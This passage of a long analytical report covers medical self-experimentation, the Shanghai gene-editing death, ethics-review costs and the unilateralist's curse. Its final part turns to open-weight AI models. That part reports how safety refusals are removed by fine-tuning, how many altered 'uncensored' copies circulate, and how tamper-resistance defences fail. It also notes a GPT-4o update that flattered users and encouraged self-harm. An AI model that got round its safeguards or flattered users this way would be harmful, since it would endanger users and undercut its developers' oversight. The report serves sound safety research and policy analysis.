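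The best-known count comes from the physician Allen Weisse, who examined 465 documented self-experiments from the past two centuries in a 2012 survey and found eight deaths, according to Endocrine News' *Mad Scientists*. Many seriously ill people would accept that 1.7% death rate for a promising treatment.

A narrower survey found more deaths. Brabin and Brabin (2024), in *The relevance to medical science of doctors’ self-challenge experiments with pathogens*, collected 182 cases in which doctors and other medical staff deliberately exposed themselves to infectious material. They list 11 deaths, or 6%. Some are arguable: one was a student who killed himself after contracting syphilis, and another was a physician who died of the disease some time after his experiments. Without those two, the rate would still be about 5%. The higher rate is unsurprising, since self-infection is probably more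 dangerous than most self-experiments. But if Weisse had found every death, a survey of infections alone could not have found more.

Both figures could be too low. Brabin and Brabin found no registry of deaths, and they think many experiments may have gone unreported. They also assumed that people had recovered unless a source stated otherwise, so they counted anyone with no recorded outcome as a survivor.

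At least seven self-experimenters have won Nobel Prizes, but their self-experiments did not always contribute to the prize. Ronald Ross won in 1902 for showing how malaria spreads. In his self-experiment, he twice swallowed cells from mosquitoes' guts because he wrongly thought people caught malaria by drinking infected water. Elie Metchnikoff, who won in 1908 for work on immunity, once tried to kill himself by injecting himself with the blood of a patient with relapsing fever.

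Some self-experimenters' mistakes affected other people. In the 1930s John Kolmer and Maurice Brodie each injected himself with his own polio vaccine and had no serious reaction. Both vaccines later caused polio in some children. Most adults then had probably already been exposed to the virus, so testing a vaccine on a healthy researcher was a poor way to learn how it would affect a child. Nicolas Chervin, a French physician, drank large amounts of a yellow fever patient's vomit and stayed well. He was right that people don't catch the disease that way, since it is spread by mosquitoes. But his report led the French Academy to end quarantine laws in 1828, and the Academy's views also influenced policy on cholera and plague, which can spread between people.

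### What one person can prove

Barry Marshall, an Australian physician, believed that a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* caused ulcers and gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Most doctors blamed acid and stress. In 1984, after a colleague examined his stomach and confirmed that it was healthy, Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacterium without his institution's knowledge. He developed gastritis and treated it with antibiotics. He shared the Nobel Prize in 2005, and by one estimate the work has saved millions of lives.

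Marshall's experiment was informative because one person could answer his question. If the bacterium could not inflame a healthy stomach, his should have stayed healthy. He also knew the condition of his stomach beforehand, and the effect appeared within days. But he developed gastritis, not an ulcer. Doctors needed later trials with many patients and comparison groups to establish that antibiotics stop ulcers from coming back.

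In 1929 the German doctor Werner Forssmann pushed a urethral catheter through a vein in his arm into his own heart, and took an X-ray to prove it. The experiment showed that a person could survive the procedure. His employer dismissed him, according to *First-in-human to proof-of-concept*, an article on early-stage drug studies. André Cournand and Dickinson Richards later refined the procedure, and the three shared the Nobel Prize in 1956.

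A self-experimenter who stays well learns much less than one who falls ill. Max von Pettenkofer, a German hygienist, swallowed cholera bacteria in 1892 to show that the germ alone could not cause serious disease. He had only a mild infection, but his colleague Rudolf Emmerich did the same that year and became severely ill. If Marshall had stayed healthy, he could not have told whether his theory was wrong or he was resistant.

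### Beata Halassy's tumour

In 2020, Beata Halassy, a virologist at the University of Zagreb, treated her own breast cancer, which had recurred twice, with viruses that infect and kill tumour cells and may also provoke the immune system to attack them. *An Unconventional Case Study of Neoadjuvant Oncolytic Virotherapy for Recurrent Breast Cancer* (Forčić, Mršić and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote, describes the treatment.

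1. Halassy told her oncologists that she would try viruses before any other treatment. They agreed to monitor her and to step in with conventional treatment if the tumour grew or she had a bad reaction.
2. Over three weeks she received seven injections into the tumour of a measles strain used in vaccines. Three injections of vesicular stomatitis virus, which mainly infects animals, followed. She had prepared both in her own laboratory, without the purification that a clinical product needs.
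3. The tumour first swelled, from 2.47 cubic centimetres to 4.28 on the eighth day. After two months it was softer and no longer invaded the muscle or skin, and surgeons removed it. It then measured 0.91 cubic centimetres.
4. She took trastuzumab, a standard drug for cancers with a protein called HER2, for a year. She was still free of cancer 45 months after surgery.

The viruses probably shrank the tumour, because she had no other treatment during those two months. Immune cells also moved into it, rising from 10% of the tumour to 45%. The size of the reduction is less certain, because the starting volume comes from scans and the final volume from a pathologist's measurement. A scan on day 41 still showed a volume of 2.17 cubic centimetres, which her team attributes to swelling from immune cells.

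It is much harder to credit the viruses with her long remission, because she also had surgery and a year of trastuzumab. The 45 months do look like an improvement, since her two earlier recurrences each came after less than two years. She tried viruses first because she expected the tumour to be triple-negative, a type with few good treatments. The biopsy showed that it had changed into a HER2-positive type, for which trastuzumab was already a standard treatment. An independent doctor might have advised her to wait for that result.

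Halassy said that journals' concerns about the ethics of self-experimentation made it hard for her to publish. The paper appeared about four years after the treatment. An ethics board had decided that it did not need to review the report because the patient had experimented on herself. In *Self-censorship*, Pugh and his co-authors conclude that publication was justified. They distinguish whether someone may experiment on herself from whether a journal should publish the experiment, and propose that editors judge each case by its risks, the person's understanding and the danger to others.

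A ban on publishing such work would discourage some reckless experiments, but it would also make the published evidence less complete. A scientist who has cured herself may keep submitting her paper after several rejections, while one whose treatment failed has less reason to persist and may be too ill to write a paper.

### How failures disappear

Selective reporting can have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose 200 people with the same chronic illness each try the same home-made treatment, and 40 improve. Half of those who improve publish their results, but only one in 20 of the others does. The table compares this with a useless treatment, after which 20 people improve because their illness eases on its own.

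| | Modest treatment | Useless treatment |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who improve | 40 | 20 |
| People who do not improve | 160 | 180 |
| Published improvements | 20 | 10 |
| Published failures | 8 | 9 |
| True rate of improvement | 20% | 10% |
| Published rate of improvement | 71% | 53% |

Someone who read every published case would conclude that the modest treatment helps most people and that the useless one works about half the time, even if every report were honest. Collecting more cases would not correct this, because if 2,000 people tried the modest treatment and published at the same rates, the published success rate would still be 71%.

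A comparison group would show that the treatment was useless, since people who took nothing would improve just as often. Self-experimenters can at best compare themselves with their own past, as Halassy did with her earlier recurrences. They also usually decide for themselves whether the treatment worked. If some of the 160 people who did not improve had a good week and called it a success, the published figure would be higher still. Halassy's case is better than most in this respect because radiologists and pathologists examined her tumour.

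Weisse's 1.7% death rate could be too high or too low. Famous scientists' deaths attract attention, so Weisse may have found most of them. But an unknown person who dies at home may never appear in a medical journal, and the coroner may not learn what they injected. Nobody can correct the rate without knowing how many people experimented and told no one.

### What review costs

The case for working outside review depends partly on how burdensome review is. *Self-censorship* notes that ethics review can be slow and expensive, and that this is a good reason not to class an activity as research unnecessarily. Weisse wrote to review boards and learned that some might refuse to approve any self-experiment, however safe.

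Some of the best evidence on review boards comes from researchers who sent one study to many of them. Lee Green, a family physician then at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues needed approval from 43 veterans' clinics for a low-risk observational study. One board exempted it, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. The median wait was more than nine months, and staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals. Since the study was the same everywhere, most of the variation must have come from the boards. Federal rules now require most federally funded studies at several American sites to use a single board, so part of this burden has gone.

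Review can also hold back something that is already helping patients. Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University led a project in Michigan that had intensive care staff follow a short checklist when inserting catheters. The checklist consisted of steps doctors were already supposed to take, such as washing their hands, and the project gave patients no untested drugs. Bloodstream infections fell by as much as two-thirds over 18 months. In 2007 the federal Office for Human Research Protections decided that the project was research and should have had fuller ethics review, and the hospitals had to stop collecting data. The office reversed course early in 2008.

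China provides evidence on a larger scale. Doctors at major Chinese hospitals can test some new therapies on patients after local review, without approval from the national drug regulator. McCarthy, in *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*, cites an analysis of these investigator-initiated trials for cell and gene therapies. Since 2015 more than a thousand have enrolled over 30,000 people, twice as many as the trials that the national regulator oversaw. Researchers evidently prefer lighter review when it is available, but we cannot tell from these figures how many of the trials a stricter regulator would have delayed, improved or rightly stopped.

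These figures leave out the studies that researchers never proposed because they expected a long fight, and the injuries that review prevented. When a board makes a researcher lower a dose, nobody can identify the patient who would have died. Critics can therefore measure the hours and delays that review causes more easily than defenders can measure the harm it prevents. The Michigan and veterans' cases are good evidence that boards review some low-risk work too heavily, but much weaker evidence that someone injecting a new gene therapy should skip review.

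### A death at a Shanghai hospital

Review has also failed to stop dangerous work. In March 2023 doctors in Shanghai diagnosed a four-year-old girl with Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that affects development. The journalist Jane Qiu, who calls the girl Mei, writes that Mei's condition was mild and that she was improving with therapy and special education. Her parents approached Qiu Zilong, a neuroscientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's medical school, and paid $860,000 towards a gene-editing treatment made for her.

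The ethics committee of Xinhua Hospital approved the trial in January 2025. On March 24 doctors injected trillions of virus particles carrying the gene editor into her spinal canal. She died on March 31, aged six. The hospital attributed her death to a complication of the therapy in which clots form in small blood vessels and damage organs.

The hospital's ethics board concluded that the death was "definitely related" to the treatment, but neither the doctors nor their institutions made it public. A district health department fined the hospital about $3,600 that September for poor oversight and failing to register the trial as commercially sponsored. One of the lead doctors received verbal counselling.

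In February 2026 Qiu Zilong's team published a paper in *Nature* on its experiments in mice and monkeys. The paper did not mention the girl or her family's money. Her parents asked the university to seek a retraction, and it refused. The death became public in late July, almost 16 months after it happened, when *Science* and Retraction Watch, which tracks problems in scientific papers, published a joint investigation. Retraction Watch (2026) then reported that *Nature* had received no information about a planned human trial. The journal added a warning to the paper on July 29.

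A Shanghai government task force announced its findings on November 13. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, investigators found these failures:

- The researchers did not pass on the results of a safety report promptly. Their paper left out negative findings and conflicts of interest.
- The hospital's scientific review was inadequate, its ethics review was lax, and the consent process was defective.
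- Some staff had accepted money and goods worth about 1.06 million yuan, or roughly $150,000, from the girl's family. They have since returned the money and goods or handed them over to the authorities.

Investigators found no fabricated data. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) reports that the team had not flagged warning signs from the monkey study, and that the consent documents did not highlight the risk of death. The university's side dismissed Qiu Zilong and a colleague, and the authorities barred both from government science projects for five years. Several others lost their posts or were demoted.

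Qiu Zilong's team went through institutional review, and the review failed. The girl's parents had gone to a leading hospital, and a committee had approved the treatment, whereas He Jiankui's approval was apparently forged. Joy Zhang, who studies the governance of science at the University of Kent, told CNN that the case was "much more worrying" than He Jiankui's because it involved established scientists at a prestigious university.

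The trial had only local approval. A national regulator might have insisted on the full monkey results first, as the FDA normally would before a first trial in people. This is a reasonable defence of national regulators but not of local committees, which are the main check on much research in the United States too. A committee depends heavily on what the researchers submit and often belongs to an institution that would benefit from a breakthrough.

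Selective reporting also happens inside institutions. The *Nature* paper described promising animal experiments and left out the one human result, which was fatal. Two more deaths in Chinese trials came to light after July, one of them undisclosed for about 15 months. Several researchers told Jane Qiu that Chinese hospitals often fail to disclose harm to patients. Neither the 30,000 people in investigator-initiated trials nor Weisse's 465 cases can therefore be used to calculate a death rate, because nobody knows how many deaths are missing.

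The two records differ in what an investigator can recover afterwards. The Shanghai task force could compare the ethics approval, the consent documents, the monkey results and the published paper, and could question people who still risked losing their jobs. The parents had recordings of Qiu Zilong's assurances. This evidence did not save the girl, and officials had done little with it until reporters intervened, but it showed which checks had failed and who was responsible. China had meanwhile changed its rules, which since May 2026 have limited such trials to top hospitals and required them to report adverse reactions.

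Self-experimenters sometimes leave good records too, as Halassy did. But she had a university laboratory, a hospital team and a reason to publish. Halford stopped following up two participants who fell ill in his St Kitts trial. If Pruitt became ill after injecting herself at home, her notebook might be the only evidence, and she would have no duty to keep one.

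## Why can one person override the caution of many?

Several scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans later said they had advised him against them. Their advice had no effect because he did not need their agreement. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue that people would act despite others' objections too often even if everyone were honest and meant well. They call this the unilateralist's curse, and it arises because the most optimistic person decides for everybody when any one of several people can act alone.

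One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people there could have released rabbits, but there were almost no wild rabbits until 1859, when a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that several scientists have made the same discovery and each must decide whether to publish it. Bostrom and colleagues model the choice in four steps:

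1. Publishing has a true value for the common good, V, which nobody knows. If V is negative, publishing does more harm than good.
2. Each scientist estimates V. The estimate equals V plus a random error, and one person's error tells you nothing about another's.
3. Each scientist publishes if their own estimate is above zero. When V is negative, this happens only if the error is larger than −V. The probability is p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x.
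4. The discovery stays secret only if all N scientists hold back. The probability that at least one publishes is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Let V be −1, and let the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A lone scientist publishes only if she overestimates V by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. With five scientists, the chance that all hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so at least one publishes 58% of the time. With twenty, at least one publishes 97% of the time. The scientists' estimates are right on average, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of twenty is usually well above the truth.

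The table gives the chance that at least one person acts, for more harmful acts and larger groups.

| True value | 1 person | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 37% | 90% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 13% |

A more harmful act requires a bigger mistake, but a large enough group will usually contain someone who makes it. The results also depend on how widely the estimates vary. If the standard deviation were 2, the second row would be the same as the first. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that people have little data on rare disasters, so their judgements of them differ widely, which makes the curse worse.

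The best-known application is to horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus that does not make people ill. A team led by the virologist David Evans built horsepox from mail-order DNA, and critics feared that the work would help someone recreate smallpox. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), two leading journals rejected the paper before PLOS One published it in January 2018. In the same magazine, Gregory Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist in a hundred pursues work that the others would leave alone.

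The arithmetic cannot show that publication was a mistake, because it does not give a value for V. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that such experiments would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits who could misuse them. Journals also reject papers for many reasons besides danger. Still, the team published the method despite the two refusals, because it needed only one journal to accept the paper.

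### Remedies, and who will use them

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who wants to serve the common good and could act alone should become less likely to act, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this.

People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If the five scientists averaged their estimates, most of their errors would cancel out, and the chance of wrongly publishing would fall from 58% to about 1%. But people may still disagree after a full discussion, and sometimes the evidence itself is dangerous to share.

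People can defer to a group, keeping their own opinions but letting a law, a custom or a vote decide what they do. If the five scientists followed a majority vote, they would wrongly publish about 3% of the time. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different sources until they had discussed the risks. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975.

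**Discounting your own estimate.** People who cannot communicate can ask what they would believe if they knew that everyone else had decided against acting. Careful bidders at auctions do something similar, because the winner is often the person who most overestimated the prize. Assuming that good and bad projects are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each person should act only if they estimate a project's value at more than 0.54 when there are two people, or more than 1 when there are four. With a threshold of 1, the chance that one of four people carries out a project worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%, but the chance that nobody carries out a project worth +1 rises from almost zero to 6%.

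People who have left institutions are the least likely to use any of these remedies. Pruitt has no colleagues to question her plans, and if her experiment may be illegal, she has a good reason not to describe it to anyone. Secrecy is common inside institutions too. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, writes that most scientists hide their plans to keep rivals from doing the work first, and therefore lose their peers' advice. He thinks other experts could have suggested safer ways for the horsepox team to get the same benefits.

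Deference is even less likely, since many people leave an institution because it has refused them or they expect it to. Discounting requires some idea of how many others considered the same step and decided against it, but people rarely announce such decisions. After an Australian team published its work on a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice, stories circulated that other researchers had quietly thrown out their virus stocks after an alarming result. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports these stories without confirming them. If they are true, the Australian team had no way to take those researchers' judgements into account.

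Researchers who leave institutions also tend to be more confident in their work than those who stay. If a review board turns away a hundred researchers and the three most certain of them carry on alone, those three have probably overestimated the value of their work the most. This is less of a problem when people leave for other reasons. Philip Kennedy, for example, left partly because his money had run out.

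### Would sensible people make this mistake?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay that applies earlier work on jury voting, objects that the model's scientists are naive. A scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes, and in that case the others must have judged publishing harmful. She has no reason to think her judgement better than theirs, so a rational scientist would hesitate even if her own evidence favoured publishing. She cannot always stay silent, though, because if everyone did, she could learn nothing from their silence. The solution is for each scientist to publish only some of the time when her evidence is favourable.

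The essay gives an example with 15 scientists whose impressions are right 75% of the time, and who consider wrongly publishing a paper as bad as wrongly withholding it. If each follows their own impression, a harmful paper comes out 99% of the time. If they reason as the essay recommends, a scientist with a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time, and a harmful paper comes out about 43% of the time. Adding more scientists barely changes that figure. With a majority vote, a harmful paper would come out less than 2% of the time.

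Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that if identical people who cannot communicate all adopt the best strategy they can share, none can improve the result by departing from it. People who agree to be cautious therefore have no reason to break the agreement, as long as they want the same outcome. Whether real people reason this way is less clear. The essay cites jury experiments in which individuals partly did, though the theory predicted the groups' verdicts less well, and a study of federal auctions in which firms' bidding was impressively rational. The firms had money at stake and could learn from earlier auctions, while someone deciding whether to release a dangerous discovery may face that choice only once.

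### Where the model fits badly

The scientists' errors may not be independent, since they might all have read the same flawed animal study. Shared errors make the curse less severe but also make majority voting a less effective remedy. If half of the variance in their errors came from a shared source, the chance that at least one of five publishes would fall from 58% to about 41%, but the chance that a majority vote goes wrong would rise from 3% to about 11%.

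The model also assumes that everyone wants the same thing and differs only in judgement. A clinic owner who profits from each injection may know that the treatment is harmful and sell it anyway. Readers who commented on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay against the principle, point out that when people's values differ, the mathematics no longer shows that they act too often. That is correct, but a selfish actor is no less dangerous. Sharing evidence or appealing to humility will not work on him, and only rules with penalties might.

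The model also assigns an act the same value whoever performs it. But an experiment that is worth doing in a hospital, with monitoring and emergency care, may not be worth doing in a garage. A skilled person's conclusion that somebody ought to run an experiment therefore doesn't imply that she should run it herself.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to carry out a project leaves out people who never learned how because they thought it was a bad idea, which biases the result towards enthusiasts. The vote may also leave out the people the project would affect. A vote on editing embryos among scientists who can edit embryos would have both problems.

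### When one person can say no

The same mathematics applies when any one party can block something good. If a project worth +1 needs the approval of five people, and each refuses if they estimate its value to be below zero, at least one will refuse 58% of the time. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, and some vetoes may reflect a mistaken judgement rather than a national interest. One of the 43 boards that considered Lee Green's study of veterans' clinics rejected it, which would have stopped the study everywhere if it had needed unanimous approval.

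*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares organizations where any one person can approve a project with organizations where several must agree. The first kind accepts more bad projects, and the second rejects more good ones. The conditions favouring the first kind seemed more plausible to Sah and Stiglitz, but they were studying economic projects, where a failure mostly costs the money invested. The balance shifts toward requiring several people to agree if one bad project can do far more harm than a good one does good.

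Excessive caution can also cause harm. In 2013, scientists who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin was known to work against it. Lewis and colleagues write that this limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that existing antitoxins did neutralize the toxin. The secrecy had delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than it looked.

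### The dissenters

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people whose refusal to defer to others turned out well for the world. They include Ignaz Semmelweis, the physician who urged doctors to wash their hands, Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false. The essay argues that people already face pressure to conform, from lost promotions to prison, and that a principle of conformity would add to it. Barry Marshall, who swallowed bacteria that most doctors thought irrelevant to ulcers, could be added to the list.

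Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might have made history worse. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. But Bostrom and colleagues add that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that a vote among the wider public might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that past scholars were too deferential for other reasons, and that the unilateralist's curse helped correct for this. Because modern science rewards originality, they think this correction is now less necessary.

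Most of these examples differ from the model. Marshall risked his own stomach. Hand-washing was cheap and doctors could have stopped at any time, so Semmelweis's critics risked little by trying it. Tubman's opponents did not share her values, and no fair vote would have excluded the people she freed. Petrov refused to help start something irreversible. These cases are good evidence against deferring to everyone about everything, but none involves someone who was right to impose a large, irreversible risk on strangers over the objections of informed peers.

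Armstrong's reply to Bostrom and colleagues helps explain why much unilateral action is harmless. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for testing, because later stages of testing are meant to catch the dangers. Someone outside institutional review works without those stages. Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most where society has no such protection, and in 2016 he gave future AI as an example.

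### An injection and a file

Suppose that twenty people, including Pruitt, each consider injecting themselves with the cholesterol construct, and that doing so is worth −1 to the person who does it. On average, about three of them will misjudge it and go ahead, and the other seventeen will be unaffected. The construct may last for years in the three who injected it, but if they fall ill, others can learn from it and the practice can stop. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse persists in a milder form for reversible acts, since harm may occur before anyone notices it. Here that harm falls on people who accepted the risk.

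Now suppose that each of the twenty people has a file with instructions for making something dangerous, and that publishing it is worth −1 to the world. The chance that at least one publishes is 97%. If anyone does, the others' restraint protects nobody, and they can't undo the publication. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that the release of model weights can't be undone either.

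Waiting sometimes achieves nothing because someone else will publish anyway, but even a short delay may give defenders time to prepare. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of open-weight releases, measures the benefit of withholding by how long it delays each kind of actor, which depends on what they could use instead. All twenty holders can justify publishing by saying that someone else will, including those who think publication would be harmful. If they all act on that reasoning, they will release a file that most of them would rather have kept secret.

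## What can a person change in a downloaded AI model, and which safeguards last?

A company that hosts a closed model can refuse requests, close accounts, ask customers to identify themselves, use separate programs to filter requests and answers, and look for patterns of misuse. It can also change or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and went back to the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released a few months later. It had more than three million downloads a month, and OpenAI could not have recalled those copies if someone had found a similar fault.

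If Pruitt runs a downloaded model on her own computer, its developer has none of these powers over her copy. The developer can stop offering the download, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests that this would slow the model's spread without reversing it. The developer can also publish a safer replacement and hope that people switch. Licence terms are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's models ended up in Chinese military use although the licence forbade it.

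Some users of open-weight models are still under supervision because they rent access from a company that runs the model on its own servers. That company can monitor customers and refuse them service, much as the developer of a closed model could. The largest models need hardware few individuals own. In CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal, Adam Hadley of the organization Tech Against Terrorism writes that nobody could run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters at home. He considers this a logistical barrier rather than a safety feature, because a host in a permissive country could offer a version without safeguards to anyone with an account.

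### What people change

People often alter a model to fit a task. A shop might train one on its past customer enquiries so that the answers follow its policies, as Pruitt might train hers on her laboratory notes. Others compress a model so that it runs on an ordinary laptop. People also build on one another's versions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, reports that 7% of downloads go to models altered at least twice.

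Making a model better at a skill such as chemistry or programming takes good examples of that skill, computing time and expertise. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing gpt-oss, trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. The altered versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

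The experiment is informative because OpenAI had better tools and more expertise than almost any outsider. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result applies only to one model and 2025 training methods. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

Removing refusals takes much less work, because the person is not teaching the model anything new. A model gets most of its knowledge from its first training on text, and the developer trains it to decline harmful requests afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites the argument that this later training is like a wrapper that leaves the model's abilities intact. Further training can undo the refusals. According to the UK AI Security Institute, people can undo current methods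 of training refusals in minutes. Hadley's CTC Sentinel article reports that some large open-weight models lost their safeguards within days of release.

### Thousands of altered copies

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the most detailed recent count, lists 12,360 Hugging Face repositories, or project pages, connected with the removal of safeguards from January 2024 to early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 held original altered models and 8,164 held compressed copies. Production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after a program released in late 2025 automated the work. Altered models are difficult to remove because deleting an original leaves its copies online. One account that had posted 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the study period, but 10a Labs reports that versions of its models remain in circulation.

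These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the search results, nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement, and several pages may hold the same model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which used a different method, counted 11,598 models without safeguards among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The models without safeguards averaged about 15,500 downloads each, but a few very popular ones raise that average a lot, since even the tenth most popular had over 2.5 million. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the models without safeguards as unsuitable for general audiences.

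Tech Against Terrorism tested how such models respond to requests for help with terrorism, grading nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. The two models whose safeguards had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. Two altered models are a small sample, and a model that complies may still give a wrong answer, especially since removing safeguards can make a model less competent.

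In the same pilot, Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight one, did best, so the pilot gives little evidence that open-weight models are less careful before anyone alters them. Safeguards on unaltered models were often weak too, and changing only the stated reason for a request raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

The clearest evidence of harm so far comes from models that make images. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation's explanation that offenders prefer these models because they can use them offline, where nobody can moderate what they make.

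### Filters and refusal training

External filters can work well while the developer controls them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that filters around one of its Claude models cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated attempts to extract dangerous information from 86% to 4.4%, though determined people may be more inventive. Someone who downloads a model can run it without such filters, because they are separate programs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes disabling external safeguards on open-weight models as trivial.

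The UK AI Security Institute still thinks developers should release filters with their models. Filters can protect against accidents and unsophisticated users, and a firm building a product on the model can use them. Pruitt might keep a filter that warned her about a dangerous mistake, but it wouldn't restrain her if she wanted to remove it.

Refusal training is harder to avoid because it changes the weights. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well it survives in 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. They altered each model in nine ways, some of them harmless fine-tuning and the rest deliberate attempts to remove safeguards. For each pairing of model and alteration, they searched for the most damaging version that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They then scored the model's answers to harmful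 requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly it complied.

Every model scored at least 0.74 under its most effective alteration, and the undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, with little loss of ability. Pruitt could therefore accidentally weaken her model's refusals while training it on her laboratory notes. Özcan and colleagues warn that ordinary tests often miss this kind of damage.

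The main experiments covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A few preliminary runs on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters gave equally high scores, so size alone does not seem to help. Hossain and colleagues tested only whether models would refuse, and did not examine models that lack dangerous knowledge altogether.

### Training a model to resist alteration

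Developers can try to make safeguards survive fine-tuning by rehearsing the attack during training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence that repeats these steps:

1. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples, as an attacker would, and records the total change in the weights, δ.
2. The developer returns to the unaltered weights, θ, and trains them on safe answers. The training reduces α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ), where L measures how far the model is from giving safe answers and α sets the balance between the two terms. The model therefore learns to answer safely both as it is and after the attack.
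3. The developer reuses the same δ for many training steps before simulating a new attack. This saves enough computing time to make each simulated attack longer and more realistic.

Compared with the next best method, the defence cut harmful answers by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% on three tests. The attacks behind these figures all used the same collection of harmful training data. The table gives the results on one of the tests when the attacker used other collections.

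| Data used in the attack | Harmful answers, ordinary safety training | Harmful answers, new defence | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Collection A | 56.0% | 18.2% | 68% |
| Collection B | 70.4% | 37.1% | 47% |
| Collection C | 76.1% | 71.4% | 6% |

An attacker can choose the data, so the last row matters most. The main experiments also used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. An earlier defence did worse than ordinary safety training in the same comparison, and 91% of the model's answers were harmful after an attack using collection A.

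Independent testers generally find such defences weaker than their inventors report. Casper and colleagues note that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers find that the best methods fail after several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. When Hossain and colleagues applied seven published defences to three models, none withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful. One defended model, which its inventors had released, resisted slightly better than the undefended version but scored only about 18% on the general knowledge test, against 45% for the original.

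Some defences helped against a deliberately weak attack. For one model, a carefully tuned defence lowered the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a strong attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of the defences in that experiment. Tamper-resistant training may therefore keep people like Pruitt from weakening a model by accident, or slow down someone who gives up easily, but it protects poorly against someone who keeps trying.

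### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the text it first trains a model on. An attacker then has to add the missing knowledge, which takes more work than recovering knowledge the model already contains. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They listed terms related to biological threats, and their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the total. A gentler version used a trained classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

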